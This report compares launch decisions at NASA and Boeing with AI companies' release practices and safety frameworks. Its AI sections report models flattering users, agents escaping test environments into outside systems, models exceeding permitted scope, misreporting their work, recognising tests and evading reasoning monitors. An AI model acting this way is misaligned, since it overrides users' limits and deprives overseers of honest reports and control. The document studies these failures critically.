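The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where two rubber O-rings should have sealed the gap. The contractor Morton Thiokol made the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed them. The two organizations had argued the night before the launch, and the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed that argument almost hour by hour.

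Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that afternoon that the launch site was expected to be far below freezing overnight and about 26°F (−3°C) at launch. They feared that the cold would harden the rubber O-rings and make them move too slowly to seal the joint. The coldest O-ring on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), so the engineers recommended waiting until the rings were at least that warm.

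Their data suggested that cold made the joints leak more, but they were limited. After the 53°F flight, the engineer Roger Boisjoly had seen jet-black soot beyond the first ring in two joints. But a flight at 75°F had also leaked, though less. When NASA staff asked Boisjoly for numbers, he had none. He and a colleague had been trying since October to get tests of how well cold rubber springs back. Marshall had two tests in which a ring sealed at 30°F, but they used a test device rather than a real joint.

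George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it. Thiokol therefore had a veto in practice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, complained that the company was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights, and that under such a rule the shuttle might not fly until April.

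Thiokol's team asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson argued their case again, with photographs and a sketch, until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice-president then told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the final decision that Thiokol would recommend launching.

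Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The data on the seals were inconclusive, which would have stopped the launch under the usual rule but allowed it under the reversed one. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that Boisjoly could never have proved that the seals would fail, since five of the joints held even on the fatal flight.

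The officials who made the final launch decision never heard about the dispute. Mulloy telephoned the shuttle programme manager at about 11:30 that night, but only to say that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes in rough seas. A written launch rule covered the weather where the boosters would land, but none covered the temperature of the joints, so Mulloy considered the temperature question settled at his own level and didn't mention it. The launch director later testified that he would have stopped the launch if he had known, though hindsight may have influenced his answer.

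### Normalisation of deviance

The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. *The Challenger Launch Decision*, by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, disputes the popular story that reckless managers overruled engineers who knew better. The book was published on the tenth anniversary of the accident (Aerossurance, *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*). Vaughan had expected to find managers breaking the rules, but found that they had mostly followed them. Over several years, engineers and managers had together learned to accept damaged O-rings.

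Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. The designers had not expected hot gas to reach the O-rings at all, so the first damaged ring was a clear warning. Engineers studied it, decided that the joint could tolerate the damage, and the shuttle flew again. After that, they treated similar damage as expected, and each safe return made slightly worse damage look acceptable. In 1985, after a flight damaged a backup ring, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches, and Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. His project did not class the erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the system for tracking anomalies from flight to flight.

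Boisjoly's testimony partly supports Vaughan. The chart he showed that night included the reasons for continuing to fly, and he said he had been comfortable with them within the range of past experience. But he had warned in an earlier memo, which the Online Ethics Center reproduces, that Thiokol was "in jeopardy of losing a flight" unless it made the joint its top priority.

Normalisation explains why the engineers had so few arguments left on the last night, since they had already accepted so much damage. It doesn't explain why Lund changed his mind within half an hour, and the commission's explanation, that the customer was unhappy, is more convincing there. The two explanations call for different remedies. Replacing the managers might be enough if they were reckless, but not if everyone involved had stopped seeing the damage as a warning. In that case, someone outside the project has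 to decide what counts as a warning.

### Columbia and the independent technical authority

On 16 January 2003, a piece of foam from the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia hit its left wing shortly after launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, and managers refused. The shuttle broke up on its return 16 days after launch, killing all seven crew members. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that the engineers had to prove there was a danger without the pictures that could have revealed it. The board wrote that NASA had "inverted" the burden of proof. Thiokol's engineers had faced the same demand before the Challenger launch in 1986.

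After foam struck the space shuttle Columbia during launch, engineers estimated the damage with a model designed for debris about 400 times smaller. They found no threat to the flight but stressed how uncertain this was. Their 40-minute briefing was reduced to a three-minute item at the managers' meeting, and the official minutes omitted it. Foam had come off the same part of the fuel tank on about a tenth of the flights with usable pictures, and by then NASA treated this as a maintenance problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that engineers as well as managers had come to accept foam loss as normal, as they had with O-ring damage before the Challenger accident.

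The Columbia Accident Investigation Board held that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the loss of the shuttle as the foam that struck its wing. After Challenger, the presidential commission had recommended an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created an office at headquarters but didn't give it that authority. Elsewhere in the agency, programmes still funded the safety staff who checked them, and those staff were largely silent during Columbia's flight.

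The board therefore called for an independent technical authority that would own the technical requirements, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. It would also grant all waivers, so a project manager in Mulloy's position could no longer waive a constraint six times. Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

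NASA created independent engineering capacity, and outside reviewers judged that it had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations due before the next flight, according to BTW Media. During that flight, in July 2005, a large piece of foam broke off another part of the tank, and NASA again stopped flying to redesign it. Before the following launch, in 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against flying. The agency's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them because he reasoned that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. The crew returned safely. The new arrangement gave nobody outside the programme a veto, but this time the objections reached the person who made the decision.

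The shuttle flew 22 missions after the Columbia accident without another fatal accident, but this is weaker evidence for NASA's reforms than it seems. NASA had lost two shuttles in the 113 flights before the reforms, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been about two in three.

### The 737 MAX: schedules, reporting lines and delegated checks

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from one sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, prepared by the committee's Democratic staff, is more prosecutorial than technical in tone, but it draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records.

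Boeing was under pressure to compete with a new Airbus model. Managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and the company rewarded the chief project engineer with restricted stock options for keeping to the schedule. In 2012, Boeing cut 2,000 hours from one set of tests of its own plane's electronics to save money. The next year, an engineer proposed adding a computer-based check on airspeed, and management rejected it, partly because of the cost and partly because it might have required airlines to train pilots in simulators.

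The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, lets some Boeing employees check the company's designs on its behalf. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. That year, one of these employees asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly, and how a faulty sensor would affect it. Both problems turned out to be central to the two crashes. Boeing did not properly address the concerns, and the employee did not pass them on to the FAA.

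Four such employees knew that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, with results the pilot considered catastrophic. Federal guidance is based on a response within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA, though it acknowledged that Boeing wasn't required to share the result. FAA managers had also sometimes overruled their own specialists at Boeing's request.

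In the summer of 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the factory, told the head of the 737 programme that the military would stop production over problems like those he was seeing. According to Pierson, the programme head replied that "the military is not a profit-making organization". Pierson was worried about assembly faults, but the fault in MCAS was in its design, so a pause might not have prevented the crashes. The Senate Commerce Committee also collected accounts from production staff of "relentless" schedule pressure.

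Until 2019, Boeing's engineers reported to managers within its separate business units, according to FlightGlobal. After the 737 Max crashes, the company's board recommended that all engineers report to the chief engineer, who reports to the chief executive (Boeing, 2019). It also recommended that the employees who act for the regulator report to a new safety organisation.

Five years later, an expert panel that conducted more than 250 interviews for the FAA found a gap between senior managers and other staff on safety culture, and interviewees doubted that they could report problems without retaliation. CNN's *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation* (2024) reports that the structure still left room for retaliation, including through decisions about salary. ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*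 reports that some employees told the panel they had raised safety concerns and then not received an expected raise. Changing who a reviewer reports to doesn't protect the reviewer unless it also changes who decides their pay.

### Giving front-line staff the power to stop

Stop-work authority is a worker's recognised right to halt an operation they believe is unsafe. It is common in the oil and construction industries. The worker calls a stop, colleagues make the site safe, and a supervisor deals with the hazard before work resumes. There is little good evidence that it prevents accidents, and the number of stops is as hard to interpret as the number of concerns engineers raise.

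A formal right to stop work can also fail in practice. NASA told the Columbia board that any employee could stop an operation at the "mere glimmer of a problem", but the board found that this was not the case. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had the same right in 2010, but nobody stopped the job before a blowout killed 11 of them, because the crew had misread a pressure test and thought the well was sealed.

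People who do see the danger may still stay silent. The National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) records a workshop where Amy Edmondson, whose research on psychological safety was discussed earlier, listed fear of seeming incompetent or negative as one reason for this silence. Another speaker, Cristina Banks, warned that rewarding people for being accident-free can discourage them from reporting accidents.

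Toyota's line-stop cord makes stopping much more ordinary. An assembly worker who notices a fault pulls the cord, which lights a sign and summons a team leader. The line stops only if they don't fix the problem before the car leaves that workstation. Workers pull the cord many times a day, so doing it doesn't take courage.

The best-known evidence comes from a General Motors factory in California that reopened in 1984 as a joint venture with Toyota. It rehired many of the old workers and soon built cars nearly as well as Toyota's factories in Japan. But the venture also changed training, job security and management, so the improvement can't be credited to the cord alone. Other car factories that copied the cord had less success where supervisors still cared mainly about output and workers were reluctant to pull it. The cord works best for faults that a worker can see, and Toyota still had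 to recall millions of cars around 2010 over accelerator pedals that could stick or catch on a floor mat.

Airlines train crews to challenge the captain. They began after several crashes in the 1970s in which a junior crew member had noticed the danger. In the worst, at Tenerife in 1977, a flight engineer asked whether another plane was still on the runway, the captain dismissed the question, and 583 people died. Crews practise raising a concern more and more firmly, and captains practise inviting challenges. In simulators, trained crews often communicate better. Researchers can't tell how many fatal crashes the training has prevented, because such crashes are rare and aircraft have also improved.

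Such training doesn't always work. It was already common in 1997, when a Korean Air jet hit a hill in Guam, killing 228 people. Investigators found that the other two crew members had failed to check the captain's approach properly. Pilots also have a reason to speak up that most engineers lack, because their own lives are at risk.

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the US nuclear regulator required power plants to have a technical adviser on each shift, an engineer who helps operators understand a problem but does not run the controls. The regulator also stations its own inspectors at each plant. Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer over the next two decades, but plants also improved their equipment and training, so it is hard to say how much these roles contributed.

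Independent oversight can fail in the nuclear industry too. In 2001, the regulator's staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year, but the regulator let it run until February. Inspectors then found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. The regulator's inspector general concluded that the regulator had allowed the delay partly out of concern about the owner's costs.

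### How much of this applies to AI companies

David Robinson, formerly of OpenAI, is among those who want AI companies to take the kind of care the nuclear industry does. At the National Academies workshop, Mark Peters of the research organisation Battelle suggested adapting nuclear safety frameworks to AI. The obvious objection is that the industries are too different. Engineers know how a seal fails and can measure the damage, but nobody has a dependable test for deception in a model. Aircraft makers need a regulator's certificate before they can sell a plane, while AI companies mostly decide for themselves when to release a model. Boeing spent more than five years on the 737 MAX, but an AI company may update a product every week.

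These differences are smaller than they look. Thiokol's engineers did not know how the joint would behave at 26°F, and the Columbia board blamed NASA for treating an experimental vehicle as a routine one. This uncertainty made it more important to require the people who wanted to launch to show it was safe. The 737 MAX's regulator relied heavily on the manufacturer's own employees, much as outsiders rely on an AI company's account of its own tests. Organisations with very different technologies and rules had the same failures, including pay that rewarded punctuality and safety staff who depended on the people they were checking.

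The slower product cycles in other industries are a more serious objection to applying their lessons to software. A company that updates its product every week cannot hold a review like NASA's each time, and stopping releases has a cost. Suppose a company plans 100 releases, one of which would do serious harm. A launch gate has an 80% chance of catching that one, but also wrongly holds up ten of the others, and each delay costs $1 million. The expected cost of the delays, including any delay to the harmful release, is $10.8 million, so the gate pays for itself only if the harmful release would have cost more than $13.5 million. The gate probably isn't worth it for a chatbot that might give clumsy answers, but it plainly is for a model that could help someone build a weapon.

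Delay can also cause harm. Critics of nuclear regulation argue that it made reactors so expensive that countries burned more coal instead, and that the pollution killed far more people than reactor accidents have. An AI company that delays a better medical model, or a fix for a faulty one, could face a similar complaint. A company that slows down alone may also let a less careful rival go first, as in the race models.

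These arguments count against applying the heaviest procedures to every release, but not against adopting the lessons that take little effort. The person who approves a launch can hear directly from the engineers who object to it, and someone outside the product team can set testers' pay. Mulloy reported the threat to the parachutes because a written rule covered it, so a company can also write down, before testing begins, which results its staff must report to whoever makes the final decision.

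## Launches under deadline: case reports from AI companies

Outsiders rely on resignation letters, leaks to journalists and the companies' own explanations to learn what warnings came before an AI launch, because no public inquiry has traced them as the presidential commission did for Challenger. These accounts all come from people with a stake in the story, but they can still show who raised a problem, who decided to go ahead and whether the company changed anything afterwards.

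### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a model designed to hold spoken conversations, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the date in advance, and that safety staff had about a week to test for catastrophic risks such as help with building weapons. OpenAI had adopted these tests only a few months earlier, in its safety framework. Staff received invitations to the launch party before the tests began. One of them told the Post that the company "basically failed at the process".

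A member of the testing team told the Post that the schedule had been tight, but that the team had finished its tests before the launch and was rethinking how to run them. OpenAI's spokesperson said the launch had been stressful but the company had not cut corners. The Wall Street Journal later reported that staff had worked 20-hour days with no time to double-check their results, and that a later analysis found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standard allowed.

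In August, three months after the launch, OpenAI published the model's system card and rated its persuasiveness a medium risk, which the safety framework permitted. OpenAI therefore doesn't seem to have launched a model that its rules would have blocked, but because the tests were rushed, it had less reason to be sure of that in May than it should have had. The case otherwise matches the earlier 12-week example, in which the launch date didn't move and the testers had less time.

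In 2025, parents sued OpenAI after their teenager died by suicide following months of conversations with ChatGPT. Their complaint cites the company's compressed testing of the model. OpenAI denies responsibility. The tests covered weapons and other catastrophic risks, so running them for longer might not have shown how the model would respond to a vulnerable user.

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in the same week as the launch. He had co-led a team that studied how to control AI systems more intelligent than people, and OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was complaining about the company's priorities over a much longer period, rather than about the launch itself. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied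 that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI then broke up the team.

### The update that users liked

A year later, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it had to withdraw within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

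The fault came from training. OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to raise its scores. For this update, engineers added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used its memory of each user. Each change had looked useful when engineers tested it alone. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

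Before the launch, the automated tests generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although researchers elsewhere in the company were studying emotional reliance on chatbots. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Experienced testers inside the company had also talked to it, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

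OpenAI then had to choose between good trial figures and a few people's unease, and it launched because users in the trial had responded well. Those figures were weaker evidence than they seemed. Trials like this one count thumbs-up ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to get them, so a model that had learned to please people would naturally do well.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished it the next day. By Sunday, it saw that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Defenders of learning through release can fairly cite this case, because within days public use exposed a fault that the formal tests had missed. However, the rollback didn't help people who had already acted on the model's encouragement.

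OpenAI said it had made the wrong decision, and it changed its rule for launches. It had mostly used its tests for deception and hallucination (invented facts) to track progress, not to block launches directly. Under the new rule, it said, behaviour problems could block a launch even if the figures looked good and the only evidence was the testers' judgement. The testers had been in much the same position as Thiokol's engineers, who had to prove that a launch was unsafe. The new rule moved some of that burden to the people who wanted to release. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to announce even small updates. The programmer Willison (2025), who had called the company's first explanation "relatively thin", compared the longer one to a good report on a service outage.

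### Google, Meta and xAI

Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023, under pressure to answer ChatGPT. Bloomberg reported that employees who tried it beforehand had found dangerous errors, including plane-landing advice that would have led to a crash. Members of the team that reviewed products for ethical risks judged that Bard wasn't ready, but according to Bloomberg, their manager, Jen Gennai, overruled them. Gennai replied that she had added to the list of risks and passed it to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited launch as an "experiment" with extra safeguards and warnings. In both accounts, the reviewers had no power to block the launch.

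A case at Meta shows that adding reviewers is not always enough. In August 2025, Reuters published parts of an internal rulebook that allowed Meta's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rulebook, so giving reviewers a stronger veto would have made no difference. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, saying they were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies.

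Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in public posts in July 2025. The company apologised and blamed a change to the model's instructions that had been live for about 16 hours. It launched its next model, Grok 4, the day after the posts but didn't publish a system card until August. Around the following New Year, users got Grok to produce sexualised images of real women and of children. CNN reported that three members of xAI's small safety team had recently left and that, according to one source, Musk had long been unhappy about restrictions on Grok. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. The company later stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. It is not publicly known whether anyone at xAI had warned against either release.

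### Slowing down and starting again

In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by escaping a test environment and entering another organisation's systems. In the best-known case, OpenAI models were involved in a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later deactivated one of the models, which was unreleased, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI also isolated its test environments more thoroughly. A launch gate cannot prevent this kind of accident, because the harm happens while the company is still testing the model.

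On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. A few days later, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to go public, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that the disagreement could put them on different release schedules. The race models describe this situation.

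OpenAI released the model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that the model had reached the critical level and says that the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful hacking. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had also built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. OpenAI reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the public product, and that GPT-6 Astra never did.

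The pause therefore visibly affected the product's safeguards, and an accident led to a new test, which is what supporters of iterative deployment hope for. But the delay lasted less than four weeks, which was short for the first model to reach OpenAI's highest level of hacking ability. Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the week of the launch.

### The launch that OpenAI cancelled

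OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October in both ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. The new model was better at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. The company cancelled the release on 28 September. The Wall Street Journal first reported the decision in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), which calls it a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release on safety grounds.

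Researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and worse at keeping to what the user had allowed, which OpenAI calls scope authorisation. The model would press on with a task without asking permission, and would sometimes use outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

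These faults were closely connected to what made the model attractive. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that Jain told the Associated Press the model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence helps an agent get past an obstacle, but the obstacle may be a deliberate limit. In the incentive model described earlier, this is a case of usefulness competing with safety.

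Jain gave the company's explanation, but she may not have made the decision herself, and the Associated Press attributes it to OpenAI as a whole. The difference matters because a head of safety who can cancel a launch alone has more authority than one who has to persuade a chief executive, even if the model stays unreleased in both cases.

The decision came at an awkward time, one day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, but caution was unusually easy to defend. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models a week earlier, after disclosing that agents had entered government websites without authorisation, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Altman was already calling for the industry to slow down. Interviewees in the earlier studies said that safety work made most progress during a crisis, and this looks like another example.

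OpenAI also gave up less than the headlines might suggest by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and still on sale, and the company had released two smaller models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Cancelling an upgrade is easier than holding back a product that a company needs to stay in business. On 26 October, OpenAI published an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra system card (2026) that covered GPT-6.1 Terra, a different model in the same series, and included sections on respecting warnings and not deceiving users.

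Even so, the cancellation is the clearest evidence here that safety staff can stop a product. It is also consistent with the rule that OpenAI adopted after the sycophancy update. A bad result for deception, which would not normally have blocked a launch in early 2025, helped to block one in 2026. But the researchers who objected to GPT-6.1 Astra had poor test results to support them, while the testers in 2025 had only a feeling. The case therefore didn't test OpenAI's promise to take such feelings seriously even when the figures look good.

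### What had changed by GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, with a system card dated 17 November. The company said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet and tightened its internal security against unauthorised behaviour by models. According to the card's summary, reproduced in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure how well a model keeps to what people want. It was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting on its work.

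That last result is uncomfortable because dishonest reporting was one of the two reasons for dropping GPT-6.1 Astra. Leaving out an obstacle may well be less serious than falsely claiming to have done something, and OpenAI itself disclosed the problem. But outsiders would need both models' scores on the same tests to tell whether the model had improved enough or OpenAI had become more willing to tolerate the fault.

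The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI safety, argued that similar scores meant OpenAI was losing ground, because models were getting better at recognising the tests. If he's right, a launch gate could work as designed and still let a worse model through. The extra time that OpenAI's testers needed in 2024 might not have been enough by late 2026 if they had spent it on the same tests.

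### Delays at Anthropic and an earlier one at OpenAI

Anthropic trained the first version of its Claude model in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. The delay meant that Anthropic did not start the public race, but one began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic made Claude generally available to businesses the following March.

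In November 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had delayed pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, for a recent model to allow for more security. If safety requirements can move the start of training, they shape the project much earlier than a review in the last week before a launch would. However, the evidence is a brief remark from the company that didn't include the model's name or the length of the delay.

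In July 2025, OpenAI had also been about to publish a model's weights for anyone to download when Altman postponed the launch indefinitely for more safety tests. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes the company as explaining that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". OpenAI released the weights in August. It had handled the sycophancy update differently three months before the delay, which makes sense because it could reverse that update.

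### Resignations and anonymous warnings

Mrinank Sharma, who had led a team researching safeguards at Anthropic, was one of two researchers who publicly explained their resignations in the same week of February 2026. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen, both in himself and in the organisation, how hard it is to let values govern actions. Anthropic thanked him for his work and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety. His letter is evidence that someone in a good position to judge felt pressure, but he didn't identify a product or decision that outsiders could check.

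Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI as it began to test ads in ChatGPT, and explained why in the New York Times. She expected the first ads to follow the company's principles, but feared that the revenue would give it a strong incentive to weaken those principles later, in a product where people confide medical fears and family problems. OpenAI says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers can't see users' conversations. The company's current conduct can't show whether Hitzig is right, because she was predicting how it would respond to incentives over time.

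David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October and criticised the company's approach to launches in an essay for The Atlantic. He described his former colleagues as intelligent people who work hard and try to make good choices, but wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking the care he thought necessary. He cited its failure to prevent the incidents during testing. His account recalls Rasmussen's description of organisations that drift towards danger without anyone deciding to be reckless.

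According to Constantin, OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures address the incidents Robinson mentioned, but not his objection to the pace. His essay appeared within a week of the GPT-6.1 Astra cancellation, OpenAI's most visible act of restraint, which had evidently not persuaded him that the company was careful enough.

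By November, the disagreement had spread from how to launch models to whether to launch them at all. Axios reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. The report draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and people who knew the models well feared executives would put profits first.

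OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". That last point is a good answer to people who want to keep the strongest models inside the companies, since unreleased models had already been involved in some of the incidents. It is also a reason to judge a company by how it trains and uses its models as well as by what it releases.

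The two dozen people who chose to talk to a reporter are a small part of two companies that employ thousands. But not all of them were disgruntled outsiders, and their main fear is close to their employers' public position. Anthropic's head of alignment had written in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". By then, people inside these companies were arguing mostly about what to do, and much less about whether the danger was real.

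### Why the public record misleads

Newspapers rarely report problems that a team finds and fixes before launch. Suppose a company plans 100 launches, and testers raise a serious concern before 20 of them. Managers fix the problem in 15 cases, publicly cancel one launch and overrule the testers four times. Two of the four overruled warnings prove correct, and the resulting harm makes the news. A newspaper reader would know of only three cases and conclude that managers overrule two out of three warnings, when they actually overruled four out of 20.

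Public cases can also make a company look more careful than it is. Overruled warnings can stay secret when nothing visibly goes wrong, and nobody hears about launches where the testers had too little time to find anything. Companies will also usually announce that they cancelled a model, which can make them look responsible, but leave journalists to discover that they shortened a test, which makes them look careless.

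*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Frimpong, a researcher at a Swiss business school, uses "ethics suppression" to mean that formal ethical oversight exists but has little practical effect on a company's decisions. This differs from ethics washing, in which a company adopts ethical language mainly for its image. With ethics suppression, people may sincerely set up a review and then lose control of it as competition grows.

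Frimpong looked at what ethics structures each company had, whether they could influence a decision, how strong the competitive pressure was, whether staff could get a concern acted on, and what eventually happened to the oversight. All four companies had visible principles and review processes, but he concludes that the people running them often had only an advisory role. At Google, responsibility was spread across engineering, policy, legal, product and research, which made disputes harder to resolve. At Meta, oversight often responded to problems after a release instead of intervening during development. Both findings fit the cases of Bard and the chatbot rulebook.

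The study is more useful for its definition than as proof that competition weakens oversight. Frimpong chose companies that had documented controversies and faced strong competition, so he had no calmer company to compare them with. He found less visible conflict at Microsoft but still counted the case as evidence that even mature oversight is at risk, which makes it hard to say what would count against his theory. He acknowledges that he coded all the material himself and used only public documents, which can't show how much influence a reviewer had in a private meeting.

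The journal accepted the paper in July 2026, two months before OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. A fair test of the paper's argument would have to include that cancellation, along with fixes that nobody outside the companies has heard of. The cancellation doesn't refute the argument, since Frimpong allows that some companies may keep strong oversight under pressure and that the influence of oversight can rise and fall.

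With little extra work, companies could publish enough information for readers to check whether deadlines shorten testing. OpenAI already publishes a system card with each major model. It could add the planned launch date, the number of days planned for testing, the number testers actually got, how many objections staff raised, and what happened to each objection. After a dozen launches, readers could see how often OpenAI shortened testing or moved the launch date.

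## Who can delay or stop a release: the rules inside AI companies

Journalists sometimes discover that a manager overruled a warning, but they seldom learn whether the company's rules allowed it. The rules are easier to study, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all publish safety frameworks. The frameworks began as voluntary promises. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, they have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, but each company still writes its own framework and can change it.

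### Who makes the decision

Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. The group works from two reports, one on the model's dangerous capabilities and one on its safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The chief executive or a delegate can accept or reject the recommendation. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

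Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) leaves release decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Every three to six months, Anthropic's specialists write a Risk Report on its released models and some internal ones, and colleagues comment on the draft. The chief executive and the officer approve the report and any plans that follow from it, then send the report and the comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on what rivals are doing, the board and the Trust must also approve the report.

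Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers models from Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory. Staff must write a safety case, which is an evidence-backed argument that they have reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. An "appropriate corporate governance body" must approve the safety case before general release, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
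|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Chief executive or delegate, on the advisory group's recommendation | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A corporate governance body |
| On what evidence? | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Report, with staff comments | Safety case |
| Can the chief executive overrule safety staff? | Yes, unless the board reverses the decision | Not alone, on paper | Depends on who sits on the body |
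| Does the rule cover internal use? | Yes, at the "critical" level | Yes, for models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones | Yes, for large-scale use of models that could speed up AI research |
| Does the company publish the decision? | Test findings, with each major release | Risk Report, with some passages removed | Test reports on leading models |

Under their written policies, no product manager at these three companies can approve a dangerous model. But a chief executive is responsible for both revenue and safety, so the same conflict remains at the top of the company. The Columbia board wanted the people who ruled on shuttle safety to have no responsibility for cost or schedule, a condition that no chief executive can meet. Anthropic's second signature helps only if the officer is willing to refuse the chief executive, and the policy has no procedure for a disagreement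 between them.

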